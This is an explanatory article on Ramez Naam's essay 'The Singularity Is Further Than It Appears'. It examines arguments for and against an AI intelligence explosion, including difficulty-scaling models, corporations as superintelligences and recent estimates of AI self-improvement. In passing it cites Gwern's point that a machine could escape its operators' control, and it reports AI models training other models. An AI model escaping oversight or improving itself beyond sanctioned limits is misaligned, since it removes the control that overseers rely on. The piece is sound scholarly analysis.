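# Ramez Naam's Essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears"

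## What the essay says and what it answers

The science-fiction author Ramez Naam published the essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" in February 2014. In futurism, the Singularity is the point at which something more intelligent than people starts to drive technological progress, and the old ways of predicting the future fail. Naam argues that an artificial intelligence able to improve itself would not suddenly become far more intelligent than humans, and that machine minds comparable to ours are a long way off. He supports this with three claims: intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises, corporations already have superhuman intelligence but have not rapidly increased it, and nobody has much reason to build a machine with a will of its own.

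### The author and the text

Naam was an unlikely person to make this case. His novels *Nexus* and *Crux* are full of brain implants and uploaded minds, and he taught at Singularity University, an institute co-founded by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity. He opens the essay by admitting that people assume he is a believer. Before writing the novels, he spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where he worked on Outlook, Internet Explorer and the search engine Bing. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he writes that he is not an AI researcher, but that for many years he managed AI researchers and work on neural networks. This background shows in the essay, where his chief example of successful AI is Google Search and he asks what a company would gain from a thinking machine.

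The essay first ran as a guest post on Charlie's Diary, the blog of the novelist Charles Stross. Stross was a sceptic too, though he concedes, in a post that survives as CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, that he cannot prove a sudden takeoff will not happen. Naam then wrote a second guest post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", to support the first with some mathematics. Both were up by 15 February 2014, when SelfAwarePatterns' *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment* (2014) passed on a rebuttal to the pair by another novelist, William Hertling. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the dispute to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody knows well enough to settle the answer.

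Most people now find a later version of the essay, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, on Naam's own blog. It is undated, but it must be later than the second guest post, because it reuses a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that Naam introduced in that post. Naam opened the February 2014 version by asking whether a Singularity was imminent, but he opens the update by asking "Is AI a Threat?" That question was prominent in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about AI. Naam responded to them in May 2015 and returned to the subject that July in a talk for the Long Now Foundation (2015), where he dismissed the darkest scenarios because "Software almost never does anything well by accident." So 2015 is a reasonable guess for the date of the update.

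One revision changes the essay's prediction about successive AIs from declining intelligence to slowing growth, so anyone quoting it needs to know which version they have. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* preserves long passages of both guest posts. In the original, Naam calculates that a superhuman AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In the update, the successor is 40% *more* intelligent than its designer, but later gains shrink.

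Naam has not changed his mind on the main point. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, published on the newsletter he started in 2026, he still holds that artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) has not arrived and that rapid self-improvement to superintelligence looks unlikely.

### Good, Vinge and the idea of a takeoff

Naam set out to answer an argument that goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than we are and could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine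 within the twentieth century.

Good's argument shows that the machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how long that would take. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the improvements can continue forever without adding up to much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who does expect an explosion, identified the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to improve minds. He also remarked that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally, so Naam's calculations, though rough, had few predecessors.

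Naam's direct target was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge presented his essay, which Naam knows as "The Coming Technological Singularity", at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, added a claim about speed to Good's argument. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he wrote, there seems to be no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with natural selection, which tests solutions in the world over generations, while humans test them in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine that ran these tests faster still would open a gap between itself and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised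 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Whether intelligence would become infinite by a fixed date depends on how quickly Vinge's "still-shorter" rounds shrink. If the first AI needs a year to design its successor and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on. These add up to two years, so an unlimited number of generations fits inside two years. If every generation also multiplies intelligence by the same factor, intelligence becomes infinite at the two-year mark. Naam reads Vinge roughly this way, describing generations that take less than a second, then less than a millisecond, then less than a microsecond. But Vinge's words also fit rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, whose sum grows without limit. On that schedule, intelligence never becomes infinite on any date, though it still eventually grows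 faster than any ordinary exponential.

In this debate, a *hard takeoff* is an intelligence explosion that takes minutes, days or weeks, while a *soft takeoff* is a rise to superhuman AI over years or decades. A hard takeoff is also called "FOOM", a name that stuck after the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the idea at length in 2008. Their essays fill a book, and they debated again in person in 2011. Vinge was less definite about pace than Naam's summary suggests. He wrote that the change would come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and elsewhere wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

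Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off early in the 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work that further progress needed. Progress would then end, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up". Naam also expects powerful machines that don't wake up, but he thinks progress will continue rapidly without any runaway. The two disagree about motives as well. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that if one party forbids it, another will get there first. Naam thinks a machine with a mind of its own offers no such advantage.

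### The argument in steps

Naam writes conversationally, and the logic is easier to judge in numbered form. The first half is about takeoff.

1. A hard takeoff requires each AI to build a smarter successor in less time than its own creation took, again and again.
2. This can continue only if the work of designing a mind grows in proportion to the mind's intelligence, or very nearly so.
3. Most interesting real-world problems get harder much faster than that. Computational chemistry is still hard after decades in which computing power per dollar rose trillions of times. Designing intelligence is probably a problem of this kind.
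4. Corporations such as the chipmaker Intel already have more than human intelligence and already use it to improve their own tools for thinking, and none has taken off.
5. The first smarter-than-human AI will still fall short of the whole mass of people and computers whose work went into it.
6. So a hard takeoff is "almost certainly wrong" as a forecast.

The second half concerns whether digital minds of any kind will arrive soon.

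7. There are two ways to get one: write it as software, or copy a human brain into a computer (uploading).
8. Nobody knows how to write a sentient mind.
9. Companies gain nothing from sentience in their products, so they will not pay for a research project of unknown length to produce it.
10. A sentient machine would raise ethical questions, such as whether switching it off is murder, that would frighten off investors and slow the research.
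11. The only known way to scan a brain finely enough for uploading destroys it, and nobody knows how much detail a working copy needs.
12. So strong AI, Naam's term for a machine that reasons in general at or above the human level, is not close.

The two halves of the argument are independent. If a laboratory built strong AI tomorrow, steps 8 to 12 would no longer hold, but steps 1 to 6 would be unaffected. In the first half, step 3 gives a theoretical reason and step 4 an observation, which Naam treats as more direct evidence of the same fact. Step 3 needs that support because it rests on an analogy with chemistry, as Naam acknowledges, and an analogy is weak grounds for "almost certainly".

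The second half has a different weakness because its subject shifts. Good defined his machine purely by what it can do, but steps 8 to 10 are about machines that feel and have wills of their own. Naam moves between those traits and general reasoning as if they came together. Yet he also describes an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with other people on its owner's behalf, and says there would be plenty of demand for one, with no sentience needed. Good's argument requires only a machine of that sort that is skilled enough at engineering.

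In step 3, Naam claims that the difficulty of improving intelligence rises more than proportionally. The example he works through in the essay is N-squared, where doubling the intelligence takes four times the work. A common summary also misreports this step, attributing to him the stronger claim that the difficulty is *exponential*, so that each added unit of intelligence multiplies the work. The second guest post includes exponential difficulty as one case among several, alongside the square and the cube, though Naam calls it "not at all unlikely" there. An objection that defeats only the exponential case therefore does not refute the essay.

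### What Naam grants

Naam is sceptical about how fast AI will advance and how close the Singularity is, but he agrees with the enthusiasts on much else. He believes that people can build minds in software, and that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy rules it out: "Minds are what brains – just matter – do." He also believes uploading is possible, and that the problems he raises with it may turn out not to matter. He says digital minds with human-level reasoning would be "a pretty tremendous thing". He expects AI without sentience to keep getting better and more useful, and calls its future "extremely bright".

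Naam gives no year for either. He says "not anytime soon" and "quite a long time to come", and the only dates he offers, 2035 to 2040, are for a supercomputer fast enough to simulate a human brain in real time, which he treats as the easy part. SelfAwarePatterns, a sympathetic reader, took the main point to be that the Singularity "isn't twenty years away", which would put it after 2034. That reading is reasonable, but Naam never committed himself to it, and his vagueness makes the second half of his case hard to test. The first half is easier to test because it predicts that gains will shrink from one generation of AI to the next.

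### The quarrel over the word

Naam also objects to the term itself, most fully in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky published on the website io9 in June 2014. An article in *Popular Science* had called Naam a "Singularity skeptic", and Dvorsky asked him what that meant. In mathematics, according to the debate, a singularity is a divide-by-zero moment, when a value goes from finite to infinite. In physics, it is the place in a black hole where the equations break down. Naam argued that smarter-than-human AI would be neither, since being twice as smart as a human does not let a machine make itself infinitely smart.

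Dvorsky replied that no one was claiming infinity, only that AI would go from very little to "a value that's pretty damned high in fairly short order". Naam answered that people should then stop using the word "singularity", because they mean different things by it and talk past each other, and because it has taken on religious overtones, with people treating it as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. He had a point about the religious overtones. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that after 2029 a diligent person will gain back more than a year of life for every year that passes. Kurzweil also said "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the room would live to five hundred.

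Dvorsky eventually agreed to retire the term and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" instead. He had first defended an older sense, an event horizon beyond which we cannot see, which is much closer to what Vinge wrote. Vinge's Singularity is "a point where our old models must be discarded", a claim about prediction that involves no infinite quantity. Naam denies in the updated essay that digital minds would be an event horizon, but he gives no argument for this, and the divide-by-zero point does not provide one.

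Recent theory supports Naam on infinite growth but gives less support to the rest of his argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up AI research, finds that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics implied. It also identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote, like the schedule of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years above. Such growth has no divide-by-zero moment, but people living through it could still find that their forecasts no longer worked.

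## The claim that each gain in intelligence is harder than the last

Naam's theoretical reason for expecting diminishing gains comes from computational chemistry, the use of computers to predict how atoms and molecules behave. The exact method is to solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs the electrons, but the computing time rises so steeply that, according to Naam, no one uses this method for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead. Naam says the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system. He adds that an approximate answer may be wrong, which would matter a good deal to an AI trying to redesign itself.

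The trillionfold rise in computing power that Naam cites helps some methods much more than others. It would allow about 40 more electrons if each one doubled the work, but a system a million times larger if the work grew as N². Programs that treat atoms as classical particles have scaled better than N² since the 1990s. Chemistry has stayed hard mostly because accurate methods scale far worse than N², yet Naam applies N² to the design of minds.

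### One calculation, two answers

The AI in Naam's example is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Gwern objected that the 2014 answer, a successor only 70% as intelligent as its designer, can't be right no matter how difficulty grows with intelligence, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort and the copy would be equally intelligent.

Naam got the 70% figure by mistakenly dividing by the square root of two instead of multiplying. If the team has an intelligence of 1, building a mind of intelligence 2 takes it four units of work under N². That mind works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it does eight units of work, enough to build a successor with an intelligence of 2.83, the square root of eight. The successor is about 40% more intelligent than the first AI, which is the figure in Naam's update. The next gain is 19%, later ones are smaller still,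 and the series levels off at "an overall doubling" of the first AI's intelligence.

So the corrected AI succeeds every time it tries to improve on itself, and still doesn't get very far.

### The model behind the chart

Naam supports the corrected version with Paul Baumbart's chart. As Gwern quotes it, the caption defines intelligence as "ability to do A.I. R&D" and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. The formula and figures that follow are reconstructed from this caption and are not Naam's or Baumbart's own.

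Suppose that building a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I to the power k, and that a mind works at a rate proportional to its own intelligence. Each generation then produces a successor with

next I = 2 × (present I)^(1/k)

For k = 2 this gives 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. In general, the limit is 2^(k/(k−1)), where the next value equals the present one.

| Difficulty exponent k | Extra work to double intelligence | Ceiling, as a multiple of the original team |
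|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 8 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 64 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | 2,048 |
| 1 | 2 times | none |

Naam reads the chart as showing no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly "or very close to linearly". That is true if a takeoff means growth without end. But the ceiling is very sensitive to the exponent k, and it can be far above the ability of the team that built the first machine. With an exponent of 1.1, which perhaps counts as very close to linear, the tenth generation is 108 times as capable as the team. Few people would call 1.5 nearly linear, but capability still levels off at eight times the team's combined research ability.

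The 2 in the formula is also an assumption. For k = 2, the ceiling would be 100 if the team could build a mind ten times as capable as itself, and 1.21 if it could manage only a 10% improvement. With the original 2, if the work is proportional to e^I, the ceiling is about 3.15. This is higher than the ceiling for the cube because the exponential rises less than the cube between 1 and 3.

Gwern argues more broadly that the growth doesn't have to be endless, because the improvements will stop above the human level wherever they stop, and a machine can escape its operators' control without approaching physical limits. Dvorsky had made much the same reply to Naam in their debate. In Gwern's reading, Good already had diminishing returns in mind when he guessed at the cost of a machine more intelligent than a person. The reply is good if the ceiling is 2,048, but if the ceiling is 4 and each step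 towards it is smaller than the last, Naam's verdict of "Not a takeoff" seems fair. The dispute is about the size of k, which can't be derived from chemistry and which researchers have since tried to estimate from the record of AI research.

The phrase "40% more intelligent" is ambiguous because intelligence has no agreed scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Baumbart's definition avoids this problem by measuring research ability directly, but the 40% then covers only research output and doesn't measure how much better the machine would be at anything else.

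### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling exists only if computing power stays fixed, every generation takes the same amount of time, and each designer starts from nothing.

Gwern disputes the assumption that computing power is fixed. If a given amount of computing produces less and less intelligence, one can equally say that each doubling of intelligence needs more computing, which a capable AI would go and get. Naam did warn that the chart leaves out the general improvement of hardware under Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, though he says it includes any hardware the AI designs for itself. The omission matters because at k = 2, if computing power doubles with each generation, intelligence eventually does too. Yudkowsky counts extra computing power as one of the things a mind can reinvest in, so he and Naam are partly arguing about different quantities. Still, building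 the chips and power stations is slow.

An AI that can't design a mind twice as good as itself in the fixed time of one generation could keep working. At k = 2, the first AI would need two generations' worth of time to double its own intelligence, the next would need four, and the one after that eight. Intelligence would have no ceiling, but each doubling would take longer than the last, the opposite of Vinge's "still-shorter time scale".

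Starting from nothing is the least realistic of the three. The formula charges every designer the full cost of its successor, as though all earlier work had vanished. Laboratories keep their code, data and experimental results. If all work accumulates, the total done so far is proportional to I^k, and it grows at a rate proportional to I. A line of calculus then gives

dI/dt ∝ I^(2−k)

At k = 1 this is exponential growth. At k = 1.5 intelligence rises with the square of time, and at k = 2 it rises in a straight line. For larger k, growth is slower still but never stops. Intelligence explodes, reaching infinity in a finite time, only if k is below 1. In steps of one generation, the N² series becomes 2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.80, and passes Naam's ceiling of 4 with the first AI's second successor. Real projects probably fall between the two models, because findings carry over from one AI to the next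 but a laboratory often has to repeat the expensive training.

Naam therefore has to give up the ceiling, but he can keep much of his conclusion. With computing power held fixed, any k above 1 makes the percentage gains shrink, whether or not work accumulates. He arguably concedes too much by allowing a takeoff at k = 1, since linear difficulty gives only a steady doubling. The exponent doesn't determine how long each doubling takes. Ten doublings take ten weeks if a generation lasts a week, and twenty years if it lasts two years.

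### How long a generation takes

Hertling, who agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, tried to quantify this. He imagined a first AI that fills 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment, and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. Testing them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, for a single round of improvement.

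Hertling's estimate is weak because it assumes the tests run one after another. He thought the AI would be too large to run many in parallel, but with a hundred times as many computers the same round would take five days. His estimate, like Baumbart's chart, therefore depends on how much computing the AI can get, and Hertling expected it to get plenty eventually. If Moore's Law continued, an AI that needed 10,000 computers would need 100 ten years later and one ten years after that. It could then spread to a huge number of machines, or run up to 10,000 times faster, without any improvement in its design. Hertling thought Naam had underrated this soft takeoff.

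Ord treats the length of a generation as the deciding factor in whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote. If generations have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become. An asymptote requires generations to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period, as happens if each takes half as long as the last. Even a modest gain of one unit per generation would then be enough. Baumbart's gains would still not produce an asymptote, because they add up to a finite total.

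This makes the case where k is below 1 less extreme. The equation above reaches infinity because it treats improvement as continuous, with no delay between having a better mind and using it. Ord thinks a minimum delay is very likely. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, and a better method for the main stage of training might take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, so he expects the improvements from rewriting them to run out quickly.

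He suggests that growth would accelerate while AI takes over the research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. He does not think this makes the process safe, since even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Testing the analogy

This arithmetic assumes that designing minds resembles simulating molecules. In chemistry, N is the size of the system being simulated, whereas in Naam's analogy it is the intelligence of the mind being designed, and nothing in chemistry shows that difficulty grows the same way with both. In the io9 debate he turned to a broader class, the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. He said that exponentially more computing yields "something like linear progress" on them. He also cited the exponential slowdown in drug development, known as Eroom's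 Law ("Moore" backwards), which, unlike the chemistry analogy, is evidence about research.

Gwern's main objection to this kind of argument is that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. One of Naam's examples was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The problem is hard in theory, but Gwern notes that researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once is also hard in theory, but programs routinely do it with millions of variables. Naam had allowed for approximation in both chemistry and the salesman problem, but he didn't consider how good an approximation might be.

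Gwern also listed a less practical way past such a barrier, that the conjecture behind it might be false. In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, turned out to be false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported OpenAI's refutation on their blog *Computational Complexity*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, found by an internal Claude model. P versus NP, the larger question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, remains open. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

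Practical performance also depends on what computer scientists call constant factors. A scaling law describes how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, but not how fast a given machine runs, and careful programming on specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster. Humans and AIs could therefore be subject to the same law and still perform very differently. This seems right, but a constant factor doesn't change the exponent. In Baumbart's model, a one-off speed-up raises the ceiling, but the gains still shrink as the ceiling gets closer.

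Gwern's last main objection is that small advantages can bring large rewards. By the standard rating formula, the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have lost only about one five-game match in 500. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and even if each extra neuron added much less than the one before, humans still remade the planet. This is a strong argument against the view that a slightly superhuman AI would hardly matter. But in this part of the essay Naam claims only that such an AI could not rapidly make itself much more intelligent, and a machine that wins nearly every match may still be unable to build a much better machine.

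Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, is the best test of the analogy. He listed it among the problems that had stayed hard after decades of effort, and in his second guest post he said that some important cases of it were exponentially difficult. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in the field's blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those then catalogued. AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. By 2025 an open model called Boltz-2 could estimate how tightly a drug binds to its target nearly as accurately as physical simulations that take about a thousand times as much computing.

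None of these systems solves the Schrödinger equation for a protein, which is still infeasible. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how it folds, and it is much weaker on proteins that have no fixed shape. Simulating what a drug does inside the body, another of Naam's examples, also remains hard, and most drugs that enter human trials still fail. So Naam was right about exact simulation, but he missed that biologists mostly wanted the shape and could get it without the exact physics.

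AlphaFold's success doesn't show that AI will make similar progress in designing intelligence. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out, one at a time, over about half a century. There is no such archive of minds more capable than our own. An AI designing its successor would have to get much of that evidence by building and testing candidates, which is the slow part of Hertling's estimate.

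## Corporations as superhuman intelligences, and the case of Intel

Naam argues from organisations as well as chemistry. He says that corporations have "vastly greater than human intelligence" and that a great many of them are working to increase it, but none has taken off. His favourite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing them, yet the time each doubling takes has stayed roughly constant. Naam says the first AI smarter than a human "may find itself with good job offers" instead of taking over the world, because it won't come close to matching the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it.

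A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. For instance, even if corporations are a poor model of a machine mind, a lone AI would still be outnumbered.

### What a group of people can and cannot do

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people expected an intelligence explosion, had already argued that organisations are superhuman intelligences, since they pursue goals, buy computing power and fund AI research. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, did not accept the label. He wanted to keep it for something at least as good as people at nearly everything, and a company that is good at drilling for oil is not usually good at composing music or proving theorems. This objection does little to weaken Naam's argument, because an intelligence explosion requires skill at designing minds, and a company with enough of that skill could undergo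 one without being versatile.

A better objection is that groups do only some kinds of work well. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of the theory of AI risk, distinguishes tasks that people can divide among themselves from tasks that they can't. Boeing designs far better airliners than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wing while another works on the landing gear. But if a company of Microsoft's size had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could not have played much better than the best player on its staff, and it would have lost to the world champion.

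Something close to this happened in 1999, when Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky says the team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but he takes the result as a sign of how poorly human brains combine. The evidence is thin because it is a single game, many of the voters were weak players, and Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum.

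His explanation is more persuasive than the result. People can share their thinking only by talking or writing. A member of the World Team who understood one aspect of the position could not copy that understanding into a hundred other people's minds, have each explore a different variation, and then merge their findings.

Arbital adds two limits that matter more for an intelligence explosion. A company thinks no faster than its employees, however many it hires. It can also reorganise departments, write rules and buy software, but it can't redesign its employees' brains, and the rules often just slow everyone down. Size also has drawbacks. When the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West analysed data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, they found that profit per employee fell as the number of employees grew.

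The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published a few months after Naam's original essay, defines three more exact terms for this. A *speed superintelligence* can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. A *collective superintelligence* combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one across many general fields. Corporations resemble the collective kind, but no existing corporation qualifies, because Bostrom's definition requires a system to far outperform all those that already exist.

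So corporations lack both speed and the ability to redesign the thinker, which Vinge's and Yudkowsky's arguments rely on. Both sides would expect corporations not to undergo an intelligence explosion, so the fact that they haven't doesn't settle the dispute. It does refute the cruder idea that anything smarter than a person will achieve runaway growth in intelligence if it tries to become smarter. Thousands of corporations fit that description and have money and a motive, yet the average one lasts 40 to 50 years.

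### Intel's engineers and Intel's chips

Intel looks like a harder case for Yudkowsky, because its product does feed back into its work. By 2013 its largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors, far too many for engineers to handle without computers.

But faster chips speed up only part of the work of designing the next generation. The design software runs faster, while the engineers think at the same speed as before. If people account for a tenth of a project's time and computers account for the rest, even infinitely fast computers would make the project only ten times faster.

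Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the engineers ran on the chips they design. Suppose that engineers at human speed double the speed of chips every 18 months. On the new chips they would think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and chip speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure, but he argues that faster researchers should beat Moore's Law, probably by a lot, because it describes what brains of constant speed achieved.

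The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which Naam denies. In a 2020 paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The steady pace that Naam noticed therefore required a steep rise in effort. This is probably the best evidence for his view that each gain is harder than the last.

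But the same figures also count against his argument. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If research ability rose in proportion to chip density, the difficulty exponent k would be about 0.2, far below the threshold of 1, and each doubling would take a little under 60% as long as the one before. That is not far from Yudkowsky's halving. He had noticed, without putting a number on it, that Intel's investment in research grew exponentially but computing power grew faster.

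Research ability would probably not keep pace with chip density, though. Engineers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for someone to build the factory. Yudkowsky himself no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much. He thought an AI would rewrite its own software and spread to existing computers long before new chips were ready. He also noted that Intel spent about 17% of sales on research and could have doubled its research staff, but had not done so to get new generations of chips twice as fast. He inferred that later discoveries depend on earlier ones, which supports Naam's doubts about speed.

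The doubling time did not stay constant either. Naam's updated essay is dated 12 May 2015 in the blog listing that includes his *Our Future Cyborg Brains* (2017). Two months later, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that moving from one generation to the next was taking the company closer to two and a half years than two. Intel slowed down even though it had more computing power to design with than ever before.

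The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest academic case on Naam's side. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process with many parts slows to the pace of whichever part is hardest to improve, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, and chess is the standard example. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially.

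How much this proves depends on the scale, because the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning, as Toby Ord pointed out. Yudkowsky also notes, as a counterexample, that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He doesn't claim that AI must follow that curve, and he warns against picking any one historical curve as the model for AI, which is what Naam does with Intel.

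### One AI against everyone who built it

A single AI slightly smarter than a person would at first be as badly outnumbered as Naam says. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* treats the first human-level AI as equal to one researcher, and assumes that the existing field of about 30,000 people improves its models of the mind at the pace of Moore's Law. If the field doubles its results every 18 months and everyone contributes equally, one researcher working alone would need roughly 45,000 years to do the same.

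Hertling replied that the AI would be one of many. He guessed that the world has between a few hundred and a few thousand very strong chess players, while millions of computers, perhaps hundreds of millions, can run a program that beats all of them. Once someone has written the best program, everyone can have it, whereas every new grandmaster has to learn the game from the beginning. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about Kasparov's opponents, who would have been far more dangerous if they could have copied their best player's skill to all the others.

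Cheap copies came much sooner than Hertling expected, which was after two decades of Moore's Law. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so the machines that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

Naam also counts too many people on the human side. He includes everyone who contributed to the hardware, even those behind advances in metallurgy and in photolithography, the technique that prints circuits onto chips. But an AI improving its own software can use existing chips, so it only has to match the people who write that software, who are far fewer. Hertling doesn't mention that copies of one mind will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so 30,000 copies would probably achieve less than 30,000 different researchers of equal skill. Even so, Naam's claim holds only while computers to run the copies are scarce.

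### AI companies that use AI to build AI

AI companies have come closer to closing the loop than Intel did, since their products can do some of the research. Whether this could lead to an explosion in software alone, with no new chips, depends on a number that researchers call r. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* defines r as the number of times output doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In Naam's terms, r is 1 divided by k, so an r above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research.

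To estimate r, researchers pick a task such as recognising images and measure how quickly better software reduces the computing needed for a given score. They compare that rate with the growth of research on the task. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI include about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such evidence in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and concluded that returns may well be high enough for software improvements alone to produce an intelligence explosion.

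Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The values in that range lead to very different futures:

| r | Equivalent k | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% shorter |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 39% shorter |

The range runs from values at which Naam is right to values at which he is badly wrong, and the middle value is just on the explosive side. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that AI, once it can do all the research, will compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. In an earlier estimate, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes, Davidson put the probability of a software-only explosion at about 65% and guessed that it would run out after a hundredfold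 to thousandfold improvement.

Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to computing, because the computing available for experiments grew alongside research on AI software. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results from two methods. Extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing under the first method, but not under the second, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest models. If the second method is right, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available.

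There are some signs that AI is beginning to help develop better AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, meaning it handled the later training that refines a model's abilities and behaviour. The same article notes that people still have to supervise many parts of the work. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028.

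Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has said that self-improvement is becoming "a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web. That is a reason to be careful with AI companies' claims about it, since their investors want to hear them.

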